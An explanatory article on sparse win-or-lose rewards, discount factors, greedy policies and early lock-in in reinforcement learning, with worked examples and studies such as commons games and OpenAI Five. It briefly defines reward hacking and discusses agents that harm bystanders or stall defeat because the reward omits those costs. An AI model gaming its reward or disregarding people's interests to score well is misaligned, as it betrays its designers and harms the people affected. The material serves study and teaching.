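# Sparse rewards and greedy policies in reinforcement learning

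## What are sparse rewards and greedy policies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score (the reward). The agent's designer decides what earns reward. In a game, the obvious choice is to reward only the result, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Such a reward is called *sparse* because it is zero on almost every step. Some agents have learned to play excellently from sparse rewards. Others settle on a quick, crude strategy that ignores everyone else's interests, and people tend to call those agents greedy.

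That behaviour can come from what the reward leaves out, how the agent searches for a strategy, or, when many agents learn side by side, which of several stable outcomes the group happens to reach. These causes are easy to confuse, partly because "greedy" and "dominant" each have more than one meaning.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position on a board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. This repeats until the game or task ends, and one complete run is called an episode. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent gets more reward.

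"More reward" needs a definition, since an action can pay now and cost later. The usual one is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, a distant reward counts nearly as much as an immediate one, though even a small discount compounds over a long game.

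The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. Similarly, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate these values. In Q-learning, a common method, it moves its estimate for an action slightly towards the reward it has just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The effect of a late reward therefore spreads backwards through the estimates one step at a time.

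*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. This approach relies heavily on the reward, because if the reward does not reflect something the designer cares about, nothing in the learning loop pushes the policy towards it.

### Sparse and dense rewards

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory. A sparse reward is zero until the last move, when the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. A *dense* reward might come after every move, positive for territory gained and negative for territory lost. With the sparse reward, each player gets only one informative number from a 200-move game, and the learning method has to work out which of the player's hundred or so moves deserve the credit.

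The two rewards also favour different play. Under the win-or-lose reward, a victory by one point earns the same reward as a victory by fifty. Rewards for territory add up to the final margin if there is no discounting, so an agent that receives them may do better by risking a safe narrow win for a chance at a much larger one. Similarly, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

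Sparse rewards appeal to designers mainly because they state little beyond the goal and take little work to write. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, used sparse and dense rewards as baselines for robot tasks. Its sparse reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The dense rewards came from the benchmarks' developers and, for humanoid robots, combined terms for tracking objects, keeping balance and getting near the goal. Each term reflects someone's opinion about how to do the task, which can be wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, warns that badly designed dense rewards lead to unintended behaviour and to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way the designer did not want.

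Sparse rewards slow down learning or prevent it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, gives a win/loss signal at the end of a long episode as its example of a sparse and delayed reward, and counts such rewards among the field's hardest challenges. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) shows why in a small setting. The system looks for short quantum circuits by applying operations to a matrix until it becomes the identity matrix. The paper describes a reward of 1 for reaching the identity and 0 before that as natural for the problem. But an untrained model would never reach the identity, so every early episode would give the same reward and the model would have nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded the model according to how far the matrix still was from the identity, then added a phase of training on the 0-or-1 reward.

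How sparse is sparse? Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, offer a formal definition. List every possible transition in the task (a state, an action, and the state that follows), and let the reward density be the share of them that pay more than the base reward, which is normally zero:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of transitions that pay above the base reward}}{\text{number of all transitions}}$$

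A task has sparse rewards if $D$ is above zero but much smaller than 1. This definition has no exact threshold, so it is more useful for ranking tasks by sparsity than for classifying them as sparse or not.

Reward density also does not measure difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which reached the goal, for a density of about 0.03. They then disabled up to four unrewarded moves, one after another. Each deletion raised the density slightly because it left fewer transitions in total but the same three rewarded ones. Yet an agent moving at random reached the goal less often as density rose. In a second experiment, agents had to block lasers for one another to reach an exit, and the researchers added a bonus for crossing each laser, given zero to four steps after the crossing. Density was the same in every version, but agents learned better policies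 the sooner the bonus came. The position of rewards therefore matters as well as their number, and sparsity alone is a weak explanation of why an agent failed.

### Three meanings of "greedy"

In the strict sense, a *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Most learning agents use a slightly looser rule. An ε-greedy agent takes the highest-valued action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise, so that it keeps trying different actions. "Greedy" describes only how the agent uses its estimates.

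Elsewhere in computer science, a "greedy" method is short-sighted and takes the best immediate gain without considering what that choice rules out later. *AlphaCNOT* uses the word this way when it warns that rewarding closeness to the goal could, in the worst case, teach the model a greedy solution no better than existing rules of thumb. In everyday speech, a greedy agent takes as much as possible for itself.

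A greedy policy, in the strict sense, need not be short-sighted or selfish. Suppose an agent can strip a tree for three apples, after which it bears nothing, or pick one apple per step for ever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stripping the tree is worth 3 and steady picking is worth 10, so the greedy policy picks steadily. Now suppose the reward also counts a neighbour's apples, and the neighbour picks twice as fast when the agent steps aside. If stepping aside brings in more fruit overall, it has the highest value, and the greedy policy does it every time. The rule for choosing actions is the same in both cases. The agent picks steadily because of the discount factor and the way the tree grows, and it steps aside because the reward includes the neighbour's apples.

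In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained ε-greedy agents in a "commons game", where apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby and never regrow in a patch that agents have picked clean. An agent alone on the map learned to harvest sustainably, with a policy close to the best possible one. Groups of agents with the same learning rule went through a long period of stripping the map of apples.

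Grasping behaviour also varies with circumstances. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes two ε-greedy learners playing a game called Gathering. Each apple gave a reward of 1. A player could also "tag" its rival with a beam, which removed the rival from play for a while but gave no reward. The agents learned to attack often when apples were scarce or a tag kept the rival out for a long time. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. This shows that an agent can be greedy in its choice of actions without being especially grasping.

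### Games with several learners

Once other agents share the environment, the return of each depends on what the others do, and some terms from game theory become necessary.

*Self-play* means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, so that the opposition improves as the agent does. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as when the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be worse than others for every player.

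A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. Leibo and colleagues use a more exact version for games with two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. Let $R$ be the payoff to each when both cooperate and $P$ the payoff to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if there is also a motive to defect. That motive can be "greed", meaning $T > R$, or "fear", meaning $P > S$. Their three standard examples are these:

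| Game | R | P | S | T | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Both |

In game theory, a *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the others do. Defection is dominant in the table's Prisoner's Dilemma because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Taking from a shared resource is often dominant too, as Perolat and colleagues note, because an agent that holds back gains nothing by it and is still harmed by what others take. People who watch training runs instead call a strategy "dominant" when it crowds out the others during learning. In Stag Hunt, defection is not dominant in the game-theory sense, since the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Yet two learners whose early partners mostly defected may both end up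 defecting permanently, and an observer could reasonably report that defection had become dominant.

Under these definitions, a symmetric two-player zero-sum game cannot be a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player zero, so $R > P$ fails and the players have no joint gain to lose. A reward based only on winning or losing can do social damage only if the setting includes teammates, a third player, a shared resource, or a human opponent whose experience matters outside the score.

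### Measuring socially sensible behaviour

The return is a natural measure of a single agent's performance. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group of agents with partly conflicting interests, and they introduced four measures.

*Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents per time step. *Equality* compares the agents' returns $R^i$ (here $R$ with an index is one agent's return over the episode, and $N$ is the number of agents):

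$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

The formula gives 1 when all agents receive equal shares and 1/12 when one agent out of twelve takes everything. *Sustainability* is the average time at which rewards arrive. It drops when agents deplete the resource early in the episode. *Peace* is the average number of agents not sitting out a penalty after a tag.

The measures can move in opposite directions. In the commons game, agents at the worst point of training gathered less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. After they learned to tag one another, efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original level while peace steadily fell. A tagged agent left the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time and the apples could recover. In another run, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove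 the others off a territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did. Total reward doesn't measure how the first group got its apples, and sustainability doesn't measure who was shut out of the lone tagger's territory. A group in which everyone gets one apple scores as well on equality as a group in which everyone gets a hundred.

Later researchers have kept these measures and added to them. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still uses all four. Leibo and colleagues had measured harm by counting how often an agent fired its beam while both players were active. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts contributions to the public good in a game where agents have to clean up waste, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures how evenly the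 agents split the cleaning. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) looks at how the worst-off agent fares. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which studies language models that share a resource, records how long the resource lasts and how often an agent takes more than the resource can sustain.

Which of these metrics deserves most weight is partly a moral question. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that the choice of metric depends on the principles under evaluation. Someone who cares about the total and someone who cares about the worst-off can disagree about whether the same run went well, and more data will not resolve their disagreement.

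Win-or-lose games pose a further difficulty because efficiency and equality are calculated from the rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so efficiency is zero however the agents behave, and the equality formula divides by zero. Researchers then have to count particular acts, such as attacks on bystanders, or ask people to watch the play and judge it. Human judges can object to things that nobody thought to count, but they can also disagree with one another, and they miss anything the recording does not show.

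## Why does a win-or-lose reward favour short strategies?

A win earns a reward of 1 however long the game lasts, and everything else earns 0. But the discount factor, γ, favours faster wins because it shrinks the reward with every step it takes to arrive. Long plans are also hard to find, but even a learner that always finds the policy with the highest expected return will choose a quick, unreliable strategy over a slow, reliable one if γ is low enough.

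### A rush and a patient plan

Suppose an agent can play a game in two ways. A rush wins 70% of games and takes 20 steps. A patient plan wins 90% and takes 100 steps. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. If each step multiplies the reward by γ, the strategies are worth

$$V_{\text{rush}} = 0.7\,\gamma^{20} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{plan}} = 0.9\,\gamma^{100}$$

(Strictly, the return leaves the first reward undiscounted, so the exponents should be 19 and 99. That divides both values by γ and does not change which is larger.)

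| γ | Rush | Patient plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.99 the best policy loses 30% of its games when it could have lost 10%. The agent has made no mistake, since the rush really does have the higher return. To find where the preference flips, set the two values equal:

$$0.7\,\gamma^{20} = 0.9\,\gamma^{100} \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma^{80} = \tfrac{7}{9} \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{1/80} \approx 0.997$$

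Only the ratio of the win rates and the difference in length matter here. The result therefore depends on how finely the designer divides up time, which has little to do with the game. If the agent acted ten times as often, the rush would take 200 steps and the plan 1,000, and the break-even γ would rise to about 0.9997. A γ of 0.999, which used to favour the plan, would now favour the rush.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove the general version for rewards of 0 or 1 at the end of an episode. If the episode ends at step $T$, a success is worth $\gamma^T$, so the agent maximizes a success rate in which early successes count for more. They also work out how close to 1 the discount factor must be. In episodes of at most $H$ steps, the discounted value stays within $\xi$ of the true success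 probability if

$$\gamma \geq (1-\xi)^{1/H}$$

For a 100-step game and a tolerance of five percentage points, the bound gives a γ of about 0.9995. The rush example requires only 0.997 because it compares two particular strategies, while the bound has to hold for every strategy.

### Putting off defeat

If a loss gives a reward of −1 and takes as long as a win, the rush is worth $(0.7-0.3)\gamma^{20}$ and the plan is worth $(0.9-0.1)\gamma^{100}$. The break-even discount factor falls to about 0.991, so in this case the penalty favours the longer plan over a wider range of discount factors.

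When the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay a loss. At γ = 0.99, a defeat ten steps away is worth −0.90 and a defeat 200 steps away only −0.13. Suppose the agent is badly behind and can either counter-attack, which settles the game in ten steps and wins 5% of the time, or hide and lose for certain in 200 steps. The counter-attack is worth about −0.81 and hiding −0.13, so the best policy is to hide, even though this gives up the only chance of winning. If the reward for a loss were 0, the agent would counter-attack, because hiding would be worth 0 and the counter-attack about 0.045. It would also counter-attack with the −1 penalty and no discounting, since −0.9 is better than −1.

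### When the preference for speed disappears

With γ = 1, the expected return in a 0-or-1 game is the probability of winning, so the patient plan is better, with 0.90 against 0.70 for the rush. Discounting is also harmless if every episode has the same length and gives its reward at the end. Adalat and colleagues show that the discount then multiplies every strategy's value by the same number, so the strategy with the highest discounted return also has the highest chance of success. In the example, an agent that won by rushing would not get its reward until step 100, so the rush would lose its advantage.

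An agent with no preference for speed can be tiresome to watch. Lc0 (2020), the project behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, added a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The developers hoped it would help the engine win in fewer moves and do less "shuffling", or moving pieces without making progress.

A γ only slightly below 1 can supply a mild preference for speed without sacrificing wins. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an approximation that holds near γ = 1. If $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ the average number of steps in a successful attempt, then

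$$V \approx p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

As γ approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the ranking of strategies depends on $p$, with length mattering only between strategies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, this ordering holds once γ exceeds some threshold below 1. The threshold depends on the task and can be very close to 1 if a short strategy succeeds almost as often as a long one.

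### Half-lives and OpenAI Five

Discount factors are easier to compare as half-lives. The half-life is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much:

$$h = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

The half-life is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. In the rush example, the break-even half-life is about 221 steps, so a 100-step plan beats the rush only if the half-life is more than twice the plan's length.

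OpenAI (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play. An average game lasts about 45 minutes. During one training run, OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as raising the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. These figures match the formula. The game ran at 30 frames per second and the networks observed every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds. The half-life is therefore 346 steps, or 46 seconds, when γ is 0.998, and 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes, when γ is 0.9997.

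Five minutes is still short for a game of this length. At γ = 0.9997, a win 20,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.0025. At γ = 0.998, the weight is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so the result has practically no influence at the start of the game. OpenAI also rewarded the agents for things like kills and net worth, which arrive much sooner than the result.

In OpenAI's later experiments, training an agent to look further ahead helped it win more often. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the time scale a "horizon", defined as the length of a step divided by $1-\gamma$, which is about 1.4 times the half-life. The researchers continued training a skilled agent, which had been trained with a three-minute horizon, using different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains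 tapered off. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a γ of 1 − 1/6300 for the system, a half-life of nearly ten minutes. The results fit the rush example, but changing γ also changes how the networks learn, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the objective.

The same caution applies to OpenAI Five's early style of play. It fought large battles early on, which led either to wins in under 20 minutes or to losses that often took more than 45. A discounted reward with a penalty for losing would favour quick wins and slow defeats. However, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the long losses to the agent having no way to recover once it fell behind, and the extra rewards probably influenced its style too.

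### Why designers discount anyway

If a game always ends, its undiscounted return is finite, so γ = 1 is a good choice in principle. For tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps returns finite and guarantees that some standard methods converge, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Designers also discount in games that end, mostly because of the limits of real learners.

One reason to use a discount factor (γ) below 1 is stability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neural-network agents generally perform much more stably with a γ below 1, even when the task itself involves no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that, for agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm, a larger γ made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. Part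 of this instability comes from variance, because a return that includes rewards far in the future also includes the randomness of everything that happens before them.

Discounting also helps when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out an earlier bound, by Jiang and colleagues, that makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the true discount factor is $\gamma$, but the agent plans with a smaller one, $\gamma'$, in a model it has estimated from $n$ samples. Its loss of value is at most

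$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma')^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that planning might choose, and it grows with $\gamma'$. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when $\gamma' = \gamma$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it shrinks with more data or a smaller $\gamma'$. An agent with little data may therefore do better by planning less far ahead. With unlimited data the second term disappears, so this reason for discounting more than the task requires no longer applies.

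*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three algorithms that barely improved at γ = 0.99 but improved substantially at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. The paper suggests that a high γ may have weakened the part of the learning signal that depended on the agent's action. Setting γ to 0 doesn't work in a game that gives a reward only at the end, because every move except the last would be worth nothing. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) makes the same point about long tasks with sparse rewards in general. Even when rewards are more frequent, the best γ depends on how far away they are. In a foraging task in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best γ rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as the researchers spread the rewards further apart.

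A designer may lower the discount factor γ just to make learning easier, but this also changes what the agent maximizes. Better learning will not remove the resulting preference for speed.

### What lower discount factors do to behaviour

Some of the clearest recent tests come from language models rewarded for a correct answer or a completed task. In these tests, a step is a token (a word or part of one) or, for a model that uses software tools, one action and the response to it.

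Mild discounting can shorten responses with little loss of accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. One model's average response on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91%. The researchers had chosen the discount factor γ that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall. When they tried a range of values on another model, lower values reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

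Stronger discounting did more damage in work by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*. They trained models to carry out tasks across several apps, with a reward for completing the task and smaller ones for progress towards it. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 in part of the training signal reduced the completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for their small, medium and large models. The medium-sized model's results show where the losses fell:

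| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward loses half its value in under 14 turns, which is less than half the average length of an attempt at a hard task. Each extra turn takes 5% off the value of all later rewards, whether or not the turn was useful, an effect Ma and colleagues call a "length tax". They found that among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest received the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases. When they recalculated the credit with γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%. The attempts were identical, so the difference can only come from the discounting.

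Discounting can also change how a model works on a problem. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with a lower γ on the correctness reward performed worse and switched approaches more often, quickly dropping any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. The researchers suspect that too little of the reward reached the early steps of a solution. If so, the lower γ interfered with learning, in addition to any preference it created for shorter answers.

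This pressure does not apply to many language models because their developers train them without discounting (γ = 1). *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that discounting is poorly suited to training language models because the all-or-nothing reward comes at the end of a response, where the discount is heaviest. If a model trained without discounting still takes shortcuts, something else must be the cause, such as a penalty for each step.

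### Indifference to what the reward omits

Discounting explains an agent's haste, but its willingness to trample on others comes mainly from what the reward leaves out. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning and so protects the queen only as far as this helps to win. The same goes for anything else without a reward of its own, including other people's interests.

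To see what this implies, write the objective with a term for harm to others:

$$J = P(\text{win}) - w \times \text{harm}$$

A pure win-or-lose reward sets $w = 0$. Suppose one strategy wins 80% of games and harms nobody, while another wins 80.1% and ruins 50 neighbours' harvests. The second scores 0.801 and the first 0.800, so a perfect learner chooses the second. It would still choose the second strategy if that ruined five million harvests, because any gain in the chance of winning outweighs any amount of harm.

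Now let $w = 0.001$ per harvest. The harmful strategy scores 0.801 − 0.05 = 0.751, and the agent leaves the harvests alone. But if ruining them raised the win rate to 90%, the strategy would score 0.85 and the agent would go ahead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating violations of norms as a penalty because, if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one may always make a violation worthwhile. In a win-or-lose game there is a limit, since the chance of winning cannot rise by more than 1. A weight above 1 per harvest would therefore rule out any strategy that ruins even one harvest when a harmless alternative exists. Discounting can undermine this protection if it also applies to the harm. At γ = 0.99, a harvest that fails 500 steps after the agent's action counts for less than 1% of its full weight.

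Leaving harm out of the reward permits it but doesn't give the agent a reason to seek it. In the Gathering game, agents attacked less when they had less to gain from it. If a harmful and a harmless strategy win equally often and equally fast, a reward with $w = 0$ ranks them equally, and a perfect learner might learn either.

Discounting breaks some of these ties. Stopping to attack a bystander for no advantage takes time, so it lowers the return. Taking a longer route to avoid harming someone also lowers it. If the path around a neighbour's crops is three steps longer than the path through them, then at γ = 0.99 the detour reduces the value of a win by about 3%, and the agent will walk through the crops.

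## Why does a learner settle on the first strategy that works?

When γ is 1, a fast win is worth no more than a slow one, so the patient plan, which wins 90% of games, is better than the rush, which wins 70%. A learning agent may still settle on the rush, because it can only learn from strategies it has tried and will almost certainly try the rush first.

### The odds of finding each strategy

Suppose the agent has four options at every choice and starts by picking at random. The rush needs three particular choices in a row, the plan needs twelve, and any other sequence loses. The chances of playing each strategy in a given game are

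$$P_{\text{rush}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{3} = \frac{1}{64} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{plan}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{12} \approx \frac{1}{16.8\text{ million}}$$

In a million random games, the agent will play the rush about 15,600 times and has only a 6% chance of playing the plan even once. Since only wins earn reward, the early learning signal depends on how often each strategy turns up and wins:

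$$\frac{0.7 \times 4^{-3}}{0.9 \times 4^{-12}} = \tfrac{7}{9}\times 4^{9} \approx 204{,}000$$

The signal favours the rush over the plan by about 200,000 to one. The plan's nine extra choices weaken its signal by a factor of 262,144, and its higher win rate strengthens it by a factor of only 1.3.

Learning is easier than this in most real games, because several versions of a plan may work, a half-finished plan may sometimes win, and a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. But the odds of success still shrink exponentially with the number of choices that have to go right. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a version of this for a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for a long chain of $H+2$ states the gradient (the signal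 the learner uses to change its policy) is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With $H = 1{,}000$, that is below $10^{-119}$. No small change to the current policy then makes a noticeable difference, even though far better policies exist.

### How learning makes the rush more likely

Many agents learn by *policy gradient*, which adjusts the policy directly so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. In the usual "softmax" version, each option $a$ has a score $\theta(a)$, and its probability $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta(a)}$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for a single choice when the learner knows the expected rewards exactly:

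$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl[r(a) - \bar r\,\bigr]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r(a)$ is the option's expected reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The score of a rare option changes slowly, however good the option is, because the change is multiplied by $\pi(a)$.

At the first choice in the game, option A begins the rush, option B begins the plan, and options C and D lead nowhere.

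1. While the agent plays at random, opening with A wins 4.4% of games and opening with B wins about one in 4.7 million. The average over all four options is 1.1%.
2. A is above average, so its probability rises.
3. B is below average, so its probability falls. B begins the best strategy in the game, but the agent can't yet carry that strategy out, so opening with B nearly always loses. The update treats it just like C and D.
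4. As the agent rushes more often and more accurately, its average win rate climbs towards 70%, and B falls further behind the average.
5. Once the agent picks A 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, it plays the plan about once in 420 million games.

B would overtake A only if the agent won more than 70% of the games it opens with B. To do that, it would have to learn to get each of the other eleven choices right about 98% of the time, but it has nearly stopped playing the games it would learn this from.

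In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) treat this as a general flaw of policy gradients. The method updates the policy in each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits that state, so the policy barely improves in states it rarely visits. They prove that a learner with exact values is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the total weight of its updates in every state grows without limit. To fix the flaw, they train one policy to earn reward and another purely to explore, and learn from the experience of both. In small test problems, this agent recovered from a bad policy better than the algorithms it was compared with.

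A learner can lock in to a worse option even when it knows the exact reward of every option. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice between three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. Each update changes an action's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. At the start of the second run, this product was about four times as large for the second-best action ($0.05 \times 0.75$) as for the best action ($0.01 \times 0.85$). Once the second-best action dominated, the average reward was near 0.9, and the best action's score rose slowly because its advantage was only 0.1 and its probability was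 tiny.

### How long does it last?

In the simplest setting, where the agent makes one choice per episode and sees only the reward for that choice, it does eventually leave a worse action for the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. The update shrinks as an action's probability approaches 1, so the agent never entirely stops trying the others. Some faster variants don't shrink the update this way and can commit to a worse action permanently.

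"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls the problem "sub-optimal policy saturation" and reports that the standard method needs a "frustratingly large amount of experience" to get out of it. For tasks with many states, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed cases in which the number of updates is at least

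$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\Omega\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". This holds even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. It is a worst case, so it doesn't tell us how long an ordinary game would take.

A small learning rate helps, but it slows learning. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward that a one-choice learner loses, as long as its learning rate is small enough. The permitted rate shrinks with the square of the smallest gap in average reward between the best action and any other, so halving that gap may force the learner to go four times as slowly to keep the guarantee. An agent that runs out of training time before it escapes its first strategy is stuck in practice, even if it would escape with unlimited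 training.

### Which moves won the game?

Even if the agent wins a game with a long plan, it still has to work out which moves helped, a problem known as *credit assignment*. The basic policy gradient with a win-or-lose reward reinforces every move in a won game equally, so a good move becomes more likely than the alternatives only because it appears in more wins than losses over many games.

The number of games an agent needs to learn whether a move helps depends on how much the move changes its win rate. If the agent wins about half its games and plays the move in half of them, it needs roughly $4/d^2$ games to distinguish a difference of $d$ in the win rate from chance. That is about 45 games for a move that adds 30 percentage points and 40,000 for a move that adds one. A rush has a few choices that can each decide the game, while a long plan often spreads its advantage over many moves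 that each add a little. Many agents also learn to estimate the value of each state, which reduces the noise, but they have to learn those estimates from the same games.

What an agent can learn from also depends on its ability. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows how learning one skill can delay learning a second. Its smallest example has two situations, each with one correct action out of two, and a policy in which one parameter affects both, so a change that helps in one situation hurts in the other. Agents that start out poor at both can have a more than 50% chance of starting in a "winner-take-all" region, where one skill improves while the other stalls or gets worse. The weaker skill then earns so little reward that learning it takes a long time.

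The same policy had no such plateau when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, because it receives those answers however badly it plays. Mixing in 10% random actions also weakened the link between poor performance and slow learning. Schaul and colleagues' agents eventually learn both skills, but someone looking at the learning curve halfway through could easily mistake the plateau for the best the agent can do.

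### Losing randomness

Researchers track how much a policy still experiments by its *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

With four equally likely options, the entropy is 1.39. When the agent picks one option 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it is 0.17, and a policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since an agent that knows the best move should play it. The loss is harmful when it happens before the agent has found the best move.

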